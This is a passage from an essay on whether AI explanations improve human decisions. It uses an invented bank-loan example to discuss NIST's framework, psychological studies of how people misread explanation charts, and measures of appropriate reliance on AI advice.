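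The loan officer can often decide without exact numbers, but not always. Suppose the bank has money for one more loan and two applicants remain, with estimated risks of 12% and 24%. Both are under the limit of 25%, so the gist "acceptable" doesn't separate them. A slightly more precise gist, "less risky", favours the first applicant. Now suppose the first loan would earn the bank 1,000 euros if the borrower repaid it and the second would earn 2,000, and that the bank would lose 5,000 on either if the borrower defaulted. The second loan is riskier but also more profitable, so "more" and "less" no longer rank the two, and the officer has to calculate:

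- First loan: 0.88 × 1,000 − 0.12 × 5,000 = 280 euros on average.
- Second loan: 0.76 × 2,000 − 0.24 × 5,000 = 320 euros on average.

The riskier loan comes out 40 euros ahead in the calculation. She may still choose the safer one, because 40 euros seems a poor reward for doubling the chance of a default. Broniatowski would call this a judgement from gist, and not automatically an error. He argues that experts often depart from rules because they recognise exceptions, though he concedes that such intuition can cause bias when it is uneducated or doesn't fit the case.

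He draws on this psychology to distinguish explanation from interpretation, a distinction NIST later used in its framework. An explanation describes in detail the mechanism behind an output, regardless of what the output means to the reader. An interpretation gives the output's essential meaning in terms of the reader's goals and values. When a car's warning light comes on, the explanation may be that the car's computer detected an irregular flow of fuel, while the interpretation is that the driver should take the car to a mechanic.

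His medical example is closer to an AI-assisted decision. A system estimates a 5% to 10% chance that a patient's respiratory infection is bacterial and advises the doctor against antibiotics. To explain the advice, it could list the weight of each symptom and show how the weights add up. To interpret the advice, it would tell the doctor that antibiotics almost certainly won't help, could have unpleasant side effects, and can harm other people by promoting resistance when used unnecessarily.

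In the loan example, the chart is an explanation in this sense. An interpretation might be: "The risk is higher than the bank accepts. He owes a lot and has only just started his job." If Broniatowski is right, the officer has to work out the gist from the chart herself, and she may get it wrong without some statistical training. He concludes that systems should give different output to different users. Developers could get a description of the mechanism, and people who know lending but not machine learning could get a simple description in familiar terms.

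One drawback of an interpretation is that it already contains part of the decision. Whoever wrote the sentence about antibiotics chose which harms to mention. A doctor may have a good reason to prescribe them anyway, and Broniatowski gives the example of a patient who is especially susceptible to bacterial infection. An interpretation also repeats any mistake in the output. If the true risk is 15%, "higher than the bank accepts" is false, and an officer who never sees the 33% can't compare it with the outcomes of similar borrowers.

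NIST's terms are also easy to confuse because its two reports use "explanation" differently. Phillips and colleagues, including Broniatowski, count any evidence, support or reasoning related to an output as an explanation. The two sentences about the applicant would therefore be an explanation in their report and an interpretation in the other.

Decades of experiments support fuzzy-trace theory, but Broniatowski could cite only preliminary data for the distinction between explaining and interpreting a model's output. A footnote mentions two early results on accuracy. In one study, a leading explanation algorithm did not make decision-makers more accurate, whereas a more accurate AI did. In the other, giving people a model with only a few inputs did not improve their predictions and may have made them less able to correct the model's mistakes by overloading them with information. NIST published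 this warning that explanations can fail to help, and may even hurt, more than a year before it issued the framework.

### No test of the decision

None of the actions that NIST suggests for MEASURE 2.8 or 2.9 is to compare people's decisions with and without an explanation. A bank could therefore follow all this guidance and still not know whether its chart improves lending. Suppose 18 of its 20 officers find the chart clear, and the bank checks the chart's fidelity, trains the officers, tests what they know about the software and counts their overrides. It could report all of this under the framework's outcomes, but it might never discover that officers with the chart accept more wrong recommendations than officers without it, as in the trial imagined earlier.

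The framework comes close to requiring the trial in places. NIST writes that managing the risks of AI meant to augment human decisions requires some baseline for comparison, though this is difficult to do systematically because AI performs tasks differently from people. It also says that measures of accuracy should take human-AI teaming into account. The Playbook text for GOVERN 3.2, as myctrl.tools reproduces it, includes tracking the outcomes of different arrangements of people and AI. A careful bank could treat these passages as a reason to run the trial, but another could report only how accurate its officers are with the software, which wouldn't show what the chart contributed.

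Some of the suggested measures could even give misleading results. For MEASURE 4.2, the Playbook text on myctrl.tools suggests evaluating how satisfied users are with the system's performance and how confident they are in it. An officer may well be more satisfied with software that lets her think less. NIST evidently knows of the problem, since its reading list for MEASURE 2.9 includes *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI Systems* by Buçinca and colleagues, but it did not turn that warning into a suggested action.

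In NIST's defence, it wrote the framework for every sector and deliberately avoided prescribing methods. No single experiment would suit a bank, a hospital and a company that compresses video. Hall also made a fair point to NIST that studies with human participants take time and are hard for smaller organisations to manage. Still, NIST could have recommended the comparison for high-stakes decisions without specifying a design or a pass mark.

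### The framework in 2026

The framework is voluntary, and NIST tells organisations that they can use as many or as few of the Playbook's suggestions as they like. Many companies have adopted the framework anyway. According to ABA Banking Journal's *ABA, associations ask administration to retain AI risk management framework* (2026), the American Bankers Association and other trade associations wrote to Commerce Department officials on 13 February 2026. They said the department was preparing "targeted modifications" to align the framework with the Trump administration's AI agenda. They asked it to preserve the core structure and functions, partly because companies had invested heavily in implementing them.

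In the same month, a partnership of financial institutions and public agencies, led by the US Treasury, completed a version for the financial sector. Mondaq's *Financial Services AI Risk Management Framework* describes it as a voluntary tool with 230 controls, grouped under NIST's four functions, and examples of effective evidence that a firm has implemented them. The bank in the loan example might well start with this version instead of NIST's more general text.

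According to a notice on the Playbook's front page, NIST was still updating its own framework at the end of August 2026 and would update the Playbook afterwards. Appendix C was still among the framework's appendices on NIST's website in July, but its future is uncertain. The associations asked the department to keep the framework's four functions, which don't include the appendix. NIST could therefore grant their request and still drop the passage on how differently people understand explanations and the call for data on why people overrule AI.

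## Why do people understand the same explanation differently?

NIST attributes the differences to people's preferences, traits and skills, but leaves open how much each matters. Researchers have tested several possible causes, including what people know about AI, what they expected it to do and how well they think they understand it. In most of these experiments, people judged a system or predicted its output instead of making a decision with it, so the results are evidence about understanding and only indirectly about decisions.

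### Background in AI

Ehsan, Passi and colleagues (2021), in *The Who in Explainable AI*, asked 96 students on an American AI course and 53 crowd workers with no knowledge of AI to imagine that they were trapped on another planet, where three robots had to fetch food for them across a field of rolling boulders and a river of lava. Participants watched videos of each robot succeeding and failing, then ranked the robots on how understandable, intelligent and friendly they seemed, how much confidence they inspired, and how willing participants would be to give them a second chance.

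The robots ran on the same algorithm and made the same moves, so only their commentary differed. One gave written reasons for its moves. Another announced them ("I will move right"). The last displayed a row of unlabelled numbers, the values the algorithm had learned for the possible moves. The robot always made the move with the highest value, so the numbers came closest to showing how it chose, but they didn't show why one move had a higher value than another.

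Across all participants, the odds of a higher rank were 5.5 times as high for the written reasons as for the announcements, and 2.66 times as high for the announcements as for the numbers. But the crowd workers significantly preferred the reasons to the announcements only on friendliness. They took it as a sign that a robot was working properly when it said it would move right and then did. The students were less impressed, and one pointed out that a simple print command could produce such sentences.

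The students liked the numbers more than the crowd workers did, with about twice the odds of ranking them higher. They found the numbers harder to understand than the announcements but judged the robot that displayed the numbers to be the more intelligent of the two. A few worked out that the robot picked the highest number. Many others assumed that the numbers followed a method and that they could use them to debug the robot once they understood what the numbers meant. The crowd workers ranked the numbers last for understandability but no lower than the rest for intelligence. One wrote, "Because I could not understand [its] output, I deemed it to be intelligent."

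Because the same algorithm chose every move, neither group had good reason to see intelligence in the numbers. Ehsan and colleagues suggest that the students had learned to associate mathematics with logic and with problems they could fix, while some crowd workers attributed whatever they couldn't understand to a higher intelligence. This is a plausible reading of the participants' comments, but the experiment did not test it. The groups may also have differed in age and occupation, so knowledge of AI may not explain the whole difference between them.

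The written reasons also deserve some suspicion, because a translation model produced them as if a person had made the moves and were thinking aloud. That makes them plausible but not necessarily faithful to how the robot chose its moves. Some students took the longer sentences as evidence of a complex thought process, and some crowd workers felt that the robot was including them in its thinking.

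### Skill with the tools

Students who had taken an AI course still read too much into numbers. In *Interpreting Interpretability*, Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020) studied people with more practical experience. They watched 11 data scientists at a large technology company explore a model that predicted which American adults earned more than $50,000 in 1994. The researchers had altered the data beforehand. For example, they had changed the ages of a tenth of the high earners to the average, 38, because people often fill in missing values with the average. The model learned that 38-year-olds were unusually likely to be high earners, and its charts showed a spike at that age.

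Only four of the 11 noticed a problem. One participant observed that age 38 seemed to have the strongest positive influence, admitted not knowing why, and decided that it "makes sense". On average, participants found 2.5 of the six problems the researchers were looking for, but rated their confidence that they understood the charts at 5.6 out of 7.

Kaur and colleagues then surveyed 197 people with experience of machine learning. About half saw SHAP charts, the kind on the loan officer's screen. The others saw charts from a generalised additive model, which makes a prediction by adding up a contribution from each input, so the chart shows the model's actual calculation. The researchers asked what the scores in a chart of a single prediction meant. Only 5.6% of participants described them accurately, and another 16.4% did so in part. A further 23.4% more or less repeated the label on the axis,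 and 54.6% didn't understand the scores at all. People who misunderstood the scores often took them for the model's predictions or the true answers.

For about half the participants, the researchers also scrambled the names of the inputs, so that the least important ones appeared most important. These participants were less confident that the model was reasonable, but they were not significantly less willing to deploy it or significantly more likely to voice a suspicion about it.

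People who had used machine learning for longer read the charts more accurately and were more reluctant to deploy the model. But the correlation between experience and confidence in the model was fairly weak, at −0.27. One participant with four years' experience saw no warning signs in the scrambled charts, while another with two months' experience worried about the spike in age. According to Kaur (2024), several other studies of practitioners and ordinary users also found that people misuse and over-trust such tools.

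### What the reader expected

Two people with the same training may still start with different beliefs about what the AI will do. In *A Psychological Theory of Explainability*, Yang, Folke and Shafto (2022) propose a precise account of how such beliefs affect how people interpret an explanation. They tested it by asking people to look at a picture and guess which of two labels an AI had given it.

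According to the theory, people who get no explanation assume that the AI sees what they see. When they get a saliency map, which highlights the parts of the picture that most influenced the AI, they compare it with the map they would have drawn to justify each label. They then shift their belief towards the label whose map is more similar to the AI's.

In an invented example, a picture shows a toaster and a quill. A woman puts the chance that the AI answered "toaster" at 70% and the chance that it answered "quill" at 30%. The saliency map then highlights mostly the quill. On a scale from 0 to 1, its similarity to the map she would draw for a toaster is 0.2, and its similarity to her map for a quill is 0.8. To calculate her new belief, Yang and colleagues would multiply each starting belief by exp[−λ(1 − similarity)], where λ controls how quickly a map loses its force as it departs from what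 she would have drawn. With λ set to 4:

- Toaster: 0.7 × exp(−3.2) ≈ 0.029
- Quill: 0.3 × exp(−0.8) ≈ 0.135

Dividing each result by the sum of the results raises the probability of "quill" from 30% to about 83%. If the map had resembled both of her own maps equally, the probability would have stayed at 30%.

To test the theory, the researchers measured what people believed without a saliency map and what maps they would draw themselves. One group of 41 people guessed the AI's labels for 89 pictures without maps. Two other groups, of 65 and 72 people, marked the regions they considered important for the correct label or for the wrong one. A final group of 46 people guessed the AI's labels using its saliency maps, and the researchers compared these guesses with the formula's predictions.

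People without maps expected the AI to be right in 73% of trials, but it was right on only 30 of the 89 pictures because the researchers had deliberately included many of its errors. The maps raised the share of correct guesses about the AI's answer by around 14 percentage points on the pictures it got wrong, but lowered that share slightly on the pictures it got right. For 33 pictures, people guessed the AI's answer less accurately with the map than without it.

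The formula's predictions had a correlation of 0.86 with how well people guessed the AI's answer for each picture. However, the researchers had not planned this analysis, and part of the correlation comes from the guesses people made without maps, which the formula uses as an input. In a planned comparison, which is more informative about the maps, the full formula predicted people's guesses significantly better than their starting beliefs alone did, lowering the mean squared error by 0.014.

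Yang and colleagues worked with group averages, so they didn't test whether two people with different expectations read the same map differently, though their theory implies that they would. They say further research is needed to know whether the theory also applies to charts of numbers. If it does, a loan officer who sees debt as the main danger will find that the loan chart matches her expectations, and will assume that the model weighs applicants much as she does. A colleague who looks mainly for a steady job will be surprised by the same chart, and may learn more from it about how the model differs from him.

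### Feeling that one understands

When a chart looks natural, a reader can easily believe she understands the model behind it. Psychologists have found similar overconfidence about bicycles, crossbows and tides. People say they understand how these things work, but rate their understanding lower after trying to explain them. Rozenblit and Keil named this the illusion of explanatory depth. It is stronger for causal mechanisms than for facts, such as the capitals of countries, or procedures, such as baking.

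*I Think I Get Your Point, AI!* (Chromik, Eiband and colleagues, 2021) lists four likely causes from the psychological literature. People overestimate how well they will remember what they have seen. They mistake knowing the names of a system's parts for knowing how the parts work together. They also have no clear idea of what a complete explanation would contain, and little practice giving one.

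Chromik and colleagues tested for the illusion in a setting very close to the loan example. Participants without technical training played private lenders on a website where individuals ask for loans. They saw a table of 16 loan requests, each with a risk of default predicted by a model that combined 100 decision trees. Each cell was shaded to show how far the fact in it had moved the prediction, according to SHAP. The researchers watched 40 people work with the table and then ran the study online with 107 crowd workers. Participants felt that they understood the model, but this feeling weakened after the researchers examined them on it.

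A fall in confidence doesn't prove that the original confidence was misplaced, since hard questions can also unsettle people who know the answers. But there is good reason to think that such tables encourage overconfidence, because they hide how facts interact. In the loan example, the model counts heavy debt more against someone newly hired, but the table shows only 12 points for debt and 6 for job tenure. An officer who remembers both numbers can still be wrong about the next applicant, who has the same debt but has spent ten years in his job.

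### Traits

*Perceived System Predictability* (Schuff, Adel and Vu, 2026) reports a more recent experiment, which compared how well people felt they could predict a system with how well they actually predicted it. The system was a simple program that labelled restaurant reviews positive or negative by adding up scores for the words. Each of 200 crowd workers saw 20 examples of its output, half of them wrong (for instance, it labelled "Wasn't good..." positive), and then predicted its labels for new sentences. Some workers saw no explanations, some saw a heatmap over the words, and others saw the same information as a bar chart.

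People who saw heatmaps felt that the program was more predictable than people who saw bar charts did, but the format had no significant effect on the accuracy of their predictions. When the researchers added random noise to versions of the program without explanations, participants' predictions became less accurate, but they felt just as able to make them. Schuff and colleagues suspect an illusion of explanatory depth. Participants could judge for themselves whether a review was positive, which may have made the program seem familiar.

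The experiment also measured need for cognition, the tendency to enjoy effortful thinking. People who scored higher on it felt somewhat better able to predict the program (a correlation of 0.25), but their predictions were not significantly more accurate (0.07). People who trusted the program more made less accurate predictions, after controlling for the other factors the researchers measured. Participants reported their trust in this particular program after using it, so the result is weak evidence about people who are trusting by nature. Schuff and colleagues did not measure curiosity or knowledge of a field such as lending, either of which could affect a loan officer's understanding more than need for cognition does.

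### One loan chart, three readers

The loan chart starts at 20% and ends at 33%, which is above the bank's limit of 25%. Debt adds the most, at 12 points. A data scientist, the loan officer and the applicant could all read these numbers correctly and still draw conclusions that the chart does not support.

The data scientist knows that 20% is the average prediction and that the points describe the model. Because debt has the largest effect, she concludes that the model relies mainly on debt. But the chart covers one applicant, and job tenure might matter more across all applicants. She may also be reassured because nothing in the chart looks strange, just as charts of faulty data reassured many of Kaur and colleagues' participants. A sensible chart for one applicant is very weak evidence that the model is accurate.

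The officer knows lending better than she knows models. She agrees that the applicant owes a lot and takes the chart as confirmation. The chart shows that the model counted his debt against him, but not whether it should have, or whether it gave the debt the right weight. She may also count an applicant's debt twice. Suppose another applicant has an estimate of 24%, just under the limit, and his chart also shows 12 points for debt. If the officer refuses him because the software "flagged" his debt, she is penalising him again for something the 24% already includes.

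The applicant wants to know what to do next. He subtracts 12 from 33, gets 21%, and concludes that he will be approved if he pays off his debt. But the 12 points are the difference between his estimate and that of someone whose debt is unknown, not someone who has none, so paying it off might lower the estimate to 18%, or only to 24%. A counterfactual, such as the one in the European notice, would show him how the estimate would change if he owed 8,000 euros less. It would not guarantee him a loan, because the officer makes the final decision and may have other reasons to refuse.

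The chart also doesn't show that paying off the debt would make him safer to lend to. If he used up his savings to do it, he might be more likely to miss a payment the next time his car broke down. The model learned that people with less debt default less often, not how paying off debt changes a particular person's risk.

### Should different readers get different explanations?

Broniatowski, who applied fuzzy-trace theory to AI explanations in his report for NIST, recommended giving different users different output. The experimental evidence for this is weak, although it seems sensible for three readers as different as these. To show that officers and data scientists need different explanations, researchers would have to give both kinds of explanation to both groups and find that each group did better with the kind intended for it. None of the experiments above did this.

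Ehsan and colleagues came closest, since both of their groups saw all three kinds of commentary. But they collected rankings, which show what people like, and both groups liked the written reasons best overall. At face value, that result supports giving everyone the same kind of explanation. They also propose, but did not test, designs for each group, such as combining numbers with written reasons for people trained in AI, and showing other people examples in which impressive-looking numbers are meaningless. The heatmaps in Schuff and colleagues' experiment are a reason for caution, because an explanation tailored to what readers find clear could make them feel better informed when they are not.

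The evidence for making explanations easier for everyone is somewhat better. In Kaur and colleagues' survey, people read the charts of the additive model more accurately and with less mental effort than the SHAP charts, although the two sets of charts described different models. Chromik writes in *Making SHAP Rap* that even machine learning experts have trouble interpreting SHAP charts, and that combining visual cues with text helps people understand. The bank could print a sentence under its chart: "These points are already included in the 33%, and they do not show what would happen if the applicant paid off his debt." This would address one of the officer's mistakes and the applicant's main one if they understood it, but they might not. Kaur and colleagues gave their participants a tutorial on the charts, and most still could not say what the scores meant.

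## How can one tell whether an explanation improved a decision?

How well a reader understands an explanation does not determine how well they decide. To find out whether its chart helps, the bank has to compare officers' decisions with and without the chart, on cases where the bank knows the right answer. The small trial imagined earlier did this with two groups of officers. A full test has four conditions: the person alone, the AI alone, the person with the AI's output, and the person with both the output and its explanation.

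### The four conditions

Suppose the bank takes 1,000 old applications from the period when it lent to everyone, so it knows who repaid. A decision counts as right if it grants a loan to someone who repaid or refuses one to someone who defaulted. The bank assigns officers to three groups at random, because the keenest might otherwise volunteer for the chart. It scores the software's recommendations separately. All the numbers are invented.

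| Condition | Right decisions out of 1,000 |
|---|---|
| Officers alone | 700 |
| Software alone | 800 |
| Officers with the recommendation | 760 |
| Officers with the recommendation and the chart | 786 |

The recommendation added 60 correct decisions and the chart another 26. If the bank had left out the group that saw only the recommendation, it would have compared 786 correct decisions with 700 and credited the chart with all 86, more than three times its real contribution.

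*Does Explainable Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?* (Alufaisan, Marusich and colleagues, 2020) shows why an experiment needs a group that sees the AI's prediction without an explanation. The researchers asked 300 crowd workers to predict either whether a defendant would reoffend or whether a person had a high income. Some workers had no help, some saw an AI's prediction, and some saw both the prediction and a rule that explained it. On the income task, both groups with AI did better than the unaided group but did not differ significantly from each other. The researchers write that without the prediction-only group, "a reasonable but flawed inference" would have been that explanations improve decisions.

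If the comparison leaves out officers who work alone, the bank can't tell whether the software itself helps. Unaided officers might have been right 820 times. In that case the software would be making officers less accurate, and the rise from 760 to 786 with the chart would only partly make up for it, so the bank would do better to switch both off.

The software's own score is the easiest of the four to get because it needs no participants. Without it, the bank wouldn't know that its officers, even with the chart, made 14 fewer right decisions than the software did. That may not matter if the law requires a person to decide, but the bank should still know how many right decisions it loses by meeting that requirement.

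### The same explanation can raise or lower accuracy

For a decision with two options, accuracy depends on how often the AI is right (p), how often people accept its right answers (a) and how often they accept its wrong ones (b). Rejecting a wrong answer means choosing the right one, so:

accuracy = p·a + (1 − p)(1 − b)

In the bank's trial, p is 0.8. Suppose that officers without the chart accept 85% of the right recommendations and 60% of the wrong ones, and that the chart raises these shares to 92% and 75%.

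- Without the chart: 0.8 × 0.85 + 0.2 × 0.40 = 76%
- With the chart: 0.8 × 0.92 + 0.2 × 0.25 = 78.6%

These are the 760 and 786 in the table. The chart made officers more willing to accept all recommendations, especially the wrong ones. They still made more correct decisions overall because right recommendations were four times as common as wrong ones. They gained 56 correct decisions by accepting more right recommendations and lost 30 by accepting more wrong ones.

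Now suppose the software is right only 60% of the time and officers react to the chart in the same way.

- Without the chart: 0.6 × 0.85 + 0.4 × 0.40 = 67%
- With the chart: 0.6 × 0.92 + 0.4 × 0.25 = 65.2%

The chart now makes decisions worse. It breaks even where the gain from accepting more right answers equals the loss from accepting more wrong ones, at p × 0.07 = (1 − p) × 0.15, which gives a p of about 0.68. (Officers might of course become warier of worse software, which would change a and b as well.)

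People outperform the AI only when the errors they catch outnumber the right answers they reject. When p is 0.8, officers with the chart catch 50 errors but reject 64 right answers, so they make 14 fewer correct decisions than the AI.

A study that reports only overall accuracy therefore answers the question for only one value of p, and the AI may be right more or less often in the experiment than in real use. If the study also reports a and b, a bank can substitute its own software's accuracy for p and roughly estimate what to expect.

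An experiment in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* shows why it is useful to report separate figures for following right advice and overriding wrong advice. Written explanations raised a score combining the two by 2.1 percentage points when the AI gave a single recommendation and by 3.8 when it gave one for each type of input. But participants overrode 40.0% of the wrong advice without explanations and 37.7% with them, which is not a significant difference. There was also no sign that the effect of explanations on people's willingness to follow advice depended on whether the advice was right. The paper cautions against reading the higher score as evidence that explanations helped people tell right advice from wrong.

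### What would the person have decided anyway?

An officer who accepts 85% of the right recommendations seems to take good advice readily. But she may have reached most of those decisions by herself before the software confirmed them. To separate advice that changed a decision from advice that merely agreed with it, Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, ask people for an answer before showing them the AI's, and then let them revise it. They calculate two measures from the cases where the person and the AI first disagree:

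- Relative AI reliance (RAIR): among cases where the person was wrong at first and the AI was right, the share in which the person switched to the right answer.
- Relative self-reliance (RSR): among cases where the person was right at first and the AI was wrong, the share in which the person kept the right answer.

Suppose the bank also collects the officers' first answers, and 700 of them are right. The officers and the software are both right on 600 files and both wrong on 100. Only the software is right on another 200, and only the officers are right on the last 100. Assume that officers never change an answer that matches the software's. Without the chart, they switch to the software's right answer on 80 of the 200 files, a RAIR of 40%, and keep their own right answer on 80 of the 100, an RSR of 80%. With the chart, RAIR rises to 68% (136 of 200) and RSR falls to 50% (50 of 100).

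Of the 680 right recommendations that officers accepted without the chart, 600 matched answers they had already reached themselves. Officers resisted the corrections they needed. The chart reduced that resistance, but it also led them to abandon more of their own right answers.

Schemmer and colleagues used the measures in an experiment with 200 people, who had to tell fake hotel reviews from genuine ones. Half saw only the AI's answer, and the other half also saw LIME's highlighting of the words that influenced it. The AI was normally right 86% of the time, but the researchers chose reviews so that it was right on only half of them, which gave them enough wrong advice to study.

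RAIR was 29.6% without the highlighting and 38.9% with it, a difference on the border of statistical significance (p = 0.05). Neither RSR (71.9% without, 69.5% with) nor final accuracy (53.9% without, 56.3% with) differed significantly between the groups. But the change in accuracy from first to final answers, which can't be calculated from final answers alone, did differ significantly (p = 0.02). The AI's advice lowered accuracy by 1.6 points in the group without highlighting and raised it by 2.5 points in the group with it.

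Schemmer and colleagues are too confident that the highlighting did more than make people follow the AI more often. They argue that otherwise RSR would also have fallen significantly. But RSR did fall by 2.4 points, and with a margin of about 3 points on each figure, the experiment could easily have missed a real drop. Participants were also barely better than chance at the task, so some of the "self-reliance" was probably people sticking with a lucky guess.

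The two measures leave out every case in which the person and the AI first agree, including those where both are wrong. In the bank's trial, both are wrong at first on 100 files, which is half of all the software's errors. Suppose an officer plans to refuse an applicant and the software also recommends refusal, but the chart then leads her to look at his debt and notice that he has repaid it. This may be the most useful thing an explanation can do, but neither RAIR nor RSR would count it. Schemmer and colleagues acknowledge that such cases matter for the combined performance of people and AI, but leave them outside their study. Raees and Papangelis describe an alternative, the "dominance view", which has a label for each of the eight combinations of first answer, advice and final answer. Only two of the 22 studies they reviewed used it.

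Asking for a first answer may also change how people behave. An officer who has committed to "grant" may defend that answer, and she has at least read the file, which she might have skipped if the recommendation had been on the screen from the start. The procedure is therefore a mild form of cognitive forcing, an interface design that makes people think about a case before or while they see the AI's answer. Of the 22 studies, 20 asked for a first answer, so their results may be more favourable than they would be in workplaces where the AI's answer comes first.

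*Measuring Human Resilience to Unreliable AI Assistance* (2026) adds that RAIR and RSR describe how a person used the AI, and that the same habit can help or hurt depending on the advice. Someone who strongly resists AI avoids bad advice but also misses useful corrections, so one still needs to count the right decisions to know whether the habit is good for the bank. Researchers haven't settled on one set of measures. According to Raees and Papangelis, 16 of the 22 studies reported accuracy, 13 overreliance, ten RAIR and only eight underreliance, which makes their results hard to compare.

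### How well could anyone have done?

The bank's officers with the chart were right 786 times and would have been right 800 times if they had always followed the software, which suggests they followed it too little. Yet 150 of their 214 mistakes came from accepting a wrong recommendation and only 64 from rejecting a right one, which suggests they followed it too much. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, point out that published experiments have produced the same contradiction, and resolve it by separating how often people follow the AI from how well they choose when to follow it.

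They define a person's reliance level as the share of disagreements in which she follows the AI. The bank's trial had 300 disagreements. Officers followed the software in 100 of them without the chart (80 rightly and 20 wrongly) and in 186 with it (136 rightly and 50 wrongly).

The next step is to work out how many files an ideally rational decision-maker would get right. She sees each file, the officer's first answer and the software's, knows how often each is right in cases of that kind, and picks one of the two answers. Suppose the only useful clue in the files is whether the applicant is an employee or self-employed. The software is right in 170 of the 200 disagreements about employees, but in only 30 of the 100 about self-employed people. The ideal decision-maker therefore follows the software for employees and the officer for the self-employed, and gets 170 + 70 = 240 of the disagreements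 right. Adding the 600 files on which the officer and the software were both right gives a total of 840.

Guo and colleagues call this score the rational benchmark. The baseline is the higher of the scores that the person and the AI each get alone, here 800. Combining the two can therefore add at most 40 right decisions. No chart can raise that limit, because the ideal decision-maker already uses everything in the file.

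The officers' shortfall from the benchmark also has two parts. Officers without the chart followed the software in 100 disagreements. If they had chosen the best 100, all of them about employees, they would have been right 770 times. The 70 decisions between 770 and 840 are the reliance loss, which comes from following the software too rarely. Following it in the wrong cases accounts for the other ten, between 760 and 770, which are the discrimination loss.

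| | Without the chart | With the chart |
|---|---|---|
| Right decisions | 760 | 786 |
| Best possible at the same reliance level | 770 | about 830 |
| Rational benchmark | 840 | 840 |
| Reliance loss | 70 | about 10 |
| Discrimination loss | 10 | about 44 |

With the chart, officers follow the software almost as often as they should (186 times, against an ideal of 200), but they have become much worse at choosing when to follow it. Telling them to trust it more would now achieve very little. It would be better to tell them that the software often fails for the self-employed.

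Guo and colleagues divide both losses by the value of combining person and AI, here 40, to compare different studies. They reanalysed three well-known experiments this way and found sources of loss that the original interpretations had not accounted for.

The framework can also score decisions in money. Accuracy treats a bad loan and a missed good one as equal errors, although in an earlier example the bank lost 5,000 euros on the first and gave up 1,000 or 2,000 on the second. Counting accepted wrong answers has a similar weakness. If the officer and the software were about equally likely to be right about an applicant, following the software was reasonable even if the applicant later defaulted. The framework assigns such a choice only a small loss, while a simple count treats it as overreliance like any other.

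The benchmark is only as good as the information used to calculate it. If an officer learned something on the telephone that isn't in the data, the researchers will set the benchmark too low. If they have few cases of each kind, they can't estimate well how often the software is right about, say, the self-employed. The ideal decision-maker can also only choose between the officer's answer and the software's, so she can't correct the 100 cases where both are wrong. RAIR and RSR leave out these cases too.

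### Satisfaction, trust and prediction

Measuring decisions this way requires people, cases with known answers and a lot of time. Asking users what they think is much quicker. *Measures for explainable AI* (2023), a guide for researchers and developers, includes a satisfaction scale on which users rate from 1 to 5 whether, for example, an explanation has enough detail, seems complete and is useful for their goals. But an officer could give the chart full marks on every item and still accept every wrong recommendation. The guide warns that people may feel satisfied when their understanding is piecemeal or flawed. People also sometimes dislike the designs that help them.

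The guide's trust scale has a similar problem. One of its eight items is that the tool is very reliable and that "I can count on it to be correct all the time." The bank's software is wrong on 200 files in 1,000, so an officer who strongly agrees is mistaken, but her answer raises the trust score. *Measures for explainable AI* stresses that mistrust can also be justified. The score is misleading when a developer reports an increase as an improvement without checking whether the software is reliable enough to justify it.

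Atf and Lewis (2025), in *Is Trust Correlated with Explainability In AI?*, pooled 90 studies and found a correlation of about 0.2 between explainability and trust, which means that explainability accounts for about 4% (0.2 squared) of the variation in trust. The average also hides large differences between the studies' results, and the paper estimates that about 78% of this variation was not due to chance. Atf and Lewis call the correlation moderate in their abstract but weak in their results, and it is weak on the scale they use. Even a stronger correlation with trust would not have shown that explanations improve decisions.

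People's own reports of how much they rely on an AI match their behaviour somewhat better, but still not closely. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, self-reported reliance correlated at 0.425 with how often people followed the AI's recommendation, which means it accounts for about 18% of the variation between people in how often they did so. Reported reliance was higher among people who used the AI's explanations more and lower among people who used the underlying evidence more. A developer who treated high reported reliance as a sign of success might therefore favour a design with which fewer people consult the evidence.

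Other researchers give people a proxy task, which stands in for the decision that the explanation is supposed to improve and is easier to score. Typically, participants see some of an AI's outputs with explanations and then predict what it will do in new cases, as in the experiments with saliency maps and restaurant reviews described earlier. An officer who can predict the software's estimates has learned how it behaves, and *Measures for explainable AI* recommends such tasks as a quick way to see what users have understood.

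But the officer's job is to predict whether the applicant will repay. Suppose she learns from the charts that the software counts debt heavily, and correctly predicts that it will put the next applicant's risk at 33%. She would get a perfect score on the proxy task. But if the 33% is far too high, as in the earlier example, her prediction gives her no reason to doubt it, and she will refuse people who would have repaid. Being able to predict the software's output helps her only if she also knows something about when it is wrong.

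The guide gives two examples of how far such measures can diverge. In one study, people who drew better diagrams of a system did not predict its behavior any better. In another, people ran a simulated industrial process well although their understanding of it was limited and even incorrect. Buçinca and colleagues gave the same warning about proxy tasks and users' opinions in the 2020 paper on NIST's reading list.

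### How often do researchers test explanations on people?

Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025), in *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, tried to count how many explainable AI papers involve people at all. They searched the research database Scopus and found 18,254 papers and preprints whose titles or abstracts mentioned explainable AI or a similar term. They then searched this set for phrases such as "user interview" or "human evaluation", which left 253 papers. Three people scored each of these and found that 16 were off topic, 109 had no human evaluation and 128, or 0.7% of the original 18,254, had one.

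The true share is probably higher. The second search required a word like "human" or "user" right before one like "experiment", "test" or "feedback", but not "study", so it could easily have missed a paper that described its "user study" in the abstract. It would probably have missed Alufaisan and colleagues' experiment with 300 participants, because the paper's abstract contains none of the required phrases. Suh and colleagues also mention an earlier review of 300 papers from leading AI conferences, in which one in five tested explanations with users. They reply to doubts about their search that even a tenfold error would raise the share to only 7%. That is fair, but the earlier review suggests that the error could be even larger, at least for leading conferences.

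Not all of the 18,254 papers needed a test of this kind, either. Some use explanations for scientific discovery, where an expert can check the finding directly. But Suh and colleagues also describe weaknesses in the 128 papers that did involve people. Thirteen did not report how many took part, and several relied on two or three experts. Many asked participants only whether they found the method explainable, or had them compare its explanations with obviously worse ones, such as some with grammatical errors.

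## Do explanations improve decisions on average?

On average, explanations add very little to what people gain from seeing the AI's answer. The best evidence comes from meta-analyses, which pool the results of many experiments. People usually decide much better with AI help than without it, but most of that gain seems to come from the answer itself.

### A common unit

Experiments measure performance in different ways, such as by accuracy or average error, so meta-analysts convert the results to a common unit. One such unit, Hedges' g, is the difference between two groups' average scores divided by the standard deviation of individual scores, with a small correction for experiments with few participants. By convention, a g of 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large.

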